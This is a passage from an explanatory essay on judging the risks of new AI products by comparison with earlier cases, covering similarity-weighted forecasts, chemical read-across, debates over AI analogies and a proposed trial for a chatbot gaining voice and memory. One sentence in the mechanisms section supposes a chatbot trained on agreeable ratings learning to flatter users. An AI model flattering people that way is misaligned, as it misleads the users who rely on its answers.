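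| Source case | Similarity (s) | Rate of harm (y) | s × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Companion apps | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| Voice assistants | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.7 | | 33.35 |

Dividing 33.35 by 1.7 gives a rate of about 19.6 per 100,000, or 98 cases among 500,000 bears. She would order a recall at 50 cases. Suppose a colleague rates companion apps at 0.2 because their users are mostly adults. The sums become 9.35 and 1.1, and the estimate falls to 8.5 per 100,000, or about 43 cases. He wouldn't order a recall, although he accepts all her data.

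With the formula, the two of them can at least see exactly where they disagree. But a weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest outcomes on the list, so if the bear were more dangerous than any earlier product, no choice of weights could show it.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests of forecasting from past cases. In one, on private equity (buying companies to sell later at a profit), forecasts based on a reference class of similar deals did better than those based on a few deals the investor knew well. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which appears to describe the same research, says investors expected about 50 percent more from deals they were working on than from similar deals elsewhere. This suggests that close knowledge of a project had made them too optimistic.

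The other test used similarity weights to forecast how much films would earn. These forecasts were better than those from regression models, which predict earnings from a film's measured features. According to McKinsey's interview with Lovallo, *How to take the ‘outside view’*, people rated how similar each film was to 40 others after seeing little more than a poster and a one- or two-line description.

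The method works well for films because there are many of them and their earnings are public. New AI products have few predecessors, and nobody has reliable figures for the harm those caused.

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that both Lovallo's team and Green and Armstrong relied on people's judgment to choose cases, so people can overlook cases that don't come easily to mind. Their own method selects cases by a rule. To forecast a company's sales, for example, the rule might be to use every past company whose profit margin was within one percentage point of that company's.

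Theising and colleagues tested rules for choosing a reference class on records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. If a class gives the right range of outcomes, about a tenth of the actual results should fall in each tenth of that range. Classes based on past profit margins came particularly close to this pattern. However, they could compare rules this way only because they had more than 300,000 yearly records, and they had to assume that markets work in much the same way over time.

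People's similarity ratings may be unreliable, so Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, inferred the weights from people's choices. Suppose an investor prefers one house to another after hearing about some past sales. Raising the profit on one of those sales by 2,000 euros would make her indifferent between the houses, and so would raising the profit on another by 1,000 euros. The second sale then has twice the weight of the first in her decision.

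The theory being tested scores each option by adding up the weighted results of past cases, without dividing by the total weight. That makes sense for choosing between options but not for estimating a rate, because the estimate would rise whenever someone remembered another case. Two experiments on property investments mostly supported the theory. In one test, though, the influence of a case depended on which other cases people had in mind. If the same is true of the safety officer, she may rate companion apps differently when toys are also on her list.

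### Read-across in toxicology

Toxicologists have gone furthest in turning comparison into a regulated procedure. The European Union requires companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they make or import in large amounts. A company can sometimes avoid a new animal test by using *read-across*, which means predicting an untested chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals that have already been tested.

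Under the European rules, the chemicals must have structures similar enough that their effects are likely to be similar or follow a regular pattern. The company can support this by showing that the chemicals share a chemical group, that the body turns them into a common substance, or that their strength changes steadily from one member of the family to the next. It must also document its reasoning and have adequate data on the related chemical from a study that exposed animals for about as long as the missing test would have.

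The EU chemicals agency's assessors then examine whether the differences in structure could make the prediction wrong. They also check for bias in the choice of similar chemicals, since a company could pick one because it is harmless.

Two things can be similar in structure but differ greatly in risk. A molecule of ethanol, the alcohol in wine, has just one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than one of methanol. But the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can blind or kill, and ethanol into acetic acid, which is much less harmful. An assessor who compared only the molecules' atoms could miss this danger, which checking what the body turns each chemical into would reveal.

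Thousands of chemicals have test results, so researchers can hide a known result and check whether read-across would have predicted it. In 2018, Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues reported such a test of an automated version of the method, covering nine kinds of health hazard. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazardous chemicals and the share of harmless chemicals that the method correctly identified. Simple read-across scored 70 to 80 percent, but only for chemicals that met certain conditions. A more elaborate version that drew on many other properties scored 80 to 95 percent.

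Even a fairly accurate method makes many mistakes when most chemicals are harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chemicals are hazardous and read-across is right 75 percent of the time for both kinds. It will miss 25 hazardous chemicals and wrongly flag 225 harmless ones, so three-quarters of its warnings will be false.

Animal tests can also give wrong results. Luechtefeld and his colleagues found that repeating a standard animal test gave the same result 78 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the hazard. Other toxicologists disputed the claim that software could outperform such tests. The error rates come from software, so they don't show how often a company's experts and the agency's assessors get a case wrong.

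Nobody can calculate similar error rates for AI products yet, but the written rules would be easier to borrow. A manufacturer who claimed that a new talking bear was as safe as an older one would have to explain what made the older bear safe, produce the test results and show that a different LLM wouldn't change them.

### Arguing from mechanisms instead

If a comparison needs this much checking, people might do better to study the product directly. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, wants people to argue about the risks of advanced AI this way, from evidence about how AI systems work. He collected comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice, and argued that they make listeners think the speaker has a detailed model of AI when the speaker has none.

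Barnett's best example is a researcher's comparison of training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. He asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever, and suspected that a friendly dog would have weakened her point. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a well-raised creature could turn on people, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to do so.

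Writing out an argument by analogy makes its unproven assumptions easier to see. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example that cigarettes and AI might both do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. The conclusion depends on AI and cigarettes being similar enough in the relevant ways, which someone still has to show.

Barnett still accepts analogies for explaining an unfamiliar idea. He also accepts them for estimating how often something happens, if people look for all the relevant cases instead of the most striking ones.

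Critics replied that comparisons are hard to get rid of. Barnett described the future he expected as one in which AIs are born into human society and shaped to fill roles in it, and one critic thought this made them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument. The critic also argued that an open analogy is easier to challenge than one hidden in a technical-sounding description.

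Definitions can also contain hidden comparisons. Krafft and colleagues, cited by LawAI, found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' definitions may direct attention toward future threats. California's definition of a companion chatbot likewise includes "human-like responses", so officials who apply it have to compare the software with a person.

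A technical definition used in place of an analogy can also go out of date, so it still needs checking. LawAI cites American export controls in the 1990s, which set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if computers would hardly improve.

This reply shows that comparisons are hard to avoid, not that they are good evidence. When people understand a mechanism, they should reason from it, as Norton would advise. If a developer trains a chatbot on ratings that favour agreeable answers, that is a better reason to expect flattery than any comparison with a courtier.

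Arguing from mechanisms is harder when the harm depends on the user. A complete account of an LLM's software wouldn't show how a lonely man will feel after talking to the LLM for six months. Until someone has studied such users over time, the best evidence comes from similar products and relationships. Comparisons with these can suggest what to measure, and people should rely on the comparisons less as the measurements come in.

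### Checking a chatbot that gains a voice and a memory

These methods can be combined into one procedure, although nobody has tested the combination. For example, a developer might plan to add a natural voice and long-term memory to a general-purpose chatbot that has so far been text-only and remembered nothing between conversations. A user who told the chatbot about his divorce could then hear it ask, in a later conversation, how the court hearing went.

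A safety reviewer begins by listing the chatbot's features. She knows that it will speak, remember facts about its users and answer questions on almost anything, and that the developer can change it overnight. She does not know how many people will use the voice for personal conversations. The engineers assume that filters they tested on short typed exchanges will work as well in an hour-long spoken conversation.

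She then picks a source case for each feature and adds a rival case that predicts a different outcome. For each case, she writes down why the feature leads to the outcome, since Hesse and Bartha both require such a connection. LawAI also recommends asking what a metaphor hides, which may help her find the rival. For instance, comparing something to a customer file hides the possibility that someone might miss it.

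| Feature | One source case and what it predicts | A rival and what it predicts | Measurement that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Kitchen speaker: short, practical requests | Phone call with a friend: longer, more personal talk | Length and topics of spoken and typed conversations |
| Memory | Customer file: less repetition, with leaks as the main danger | Old friend: attachment, and distress if the memory goes | How users feel when the memory is off for a week |
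| Answers on any subject | Reference book: people look things up and compare sources | Family doctor: people trust advice more once it reflects their history | How often users notice a planted, harmless error |
| Overnight changes | Routine software update: few people notice | Friend whose personality changes: users feel a loss | Users' mood and complaints before and after an update |

Before collecting any data, the reviewer estimates the probability of each prediction. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice on loneliness or dependence, so she might give the phone call analogy only a 30 percent chance of being the better guide. The trial is less useful for estimating the old friend analogy's chances because it didn't compare chatbots with and without memory.

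Judging each feature separately can miss risks that appear only when features are combined, just as clearing a hip implant without testing its parts together can miss problems with the whole implant. For example, a voice or a memory might be harmless in a chatbot that has only one of them, but having both makes the chatbot much easier to treat as a friend.

The reviewer therefore randomly assigns willing users to four groups: one with neither new feature, one with the voice, one with the memory and one with both. Suppose 4 percent of the group with neither feature discuss personal problems with the chatbot on most days, compared with 5 percent of the group with the voice and 6 percent of the group with the memory. If the effects add up, the figure for the group with both should be about 7 percent. A result of 15 percent would mean that the combination has an effect she would not have predicted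 from either source case.

These figures are invented, but to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 4 and 7 percent, she would need about 900 people in each group. The trial should last months, because in the first week the chatbot has almost nothing to remember. If the old friend turns out to be the right comparison, turning off the memory for a week could upset people, so she should tell them about it before they join and restore the memory whenever they ask.

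The reviewer also needs to answer Alexander's Question before the results arrive. For example, she might decide to limit the chatbot's memory to practical facts, such as a user's allergies, if people with both features spend at least 10 percent less time with friends than people with neither. A threshold like this will be much harder to agree on once the company has advertised the memory and users have come to like it.

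Finally, she sets a date to review the comparisons, perhaps six months after launch, or sooner if the developer replaces the underlying model. One lesson History News Network draws from a later pandemic plan is that officials should re-evaluate a programme periodically.

At the review she compares the results with her written predictions. If people mostly use the voice to set timers but become distressed when the memory is off, she can drop the comparison to a phone call and keep the one to an old friend. She may also find that thousands of people use the chatbot for something that wasn't in her table, such as rehearsing arguments with their spouses. She would then need a new row, with two new source cases and another measurement.
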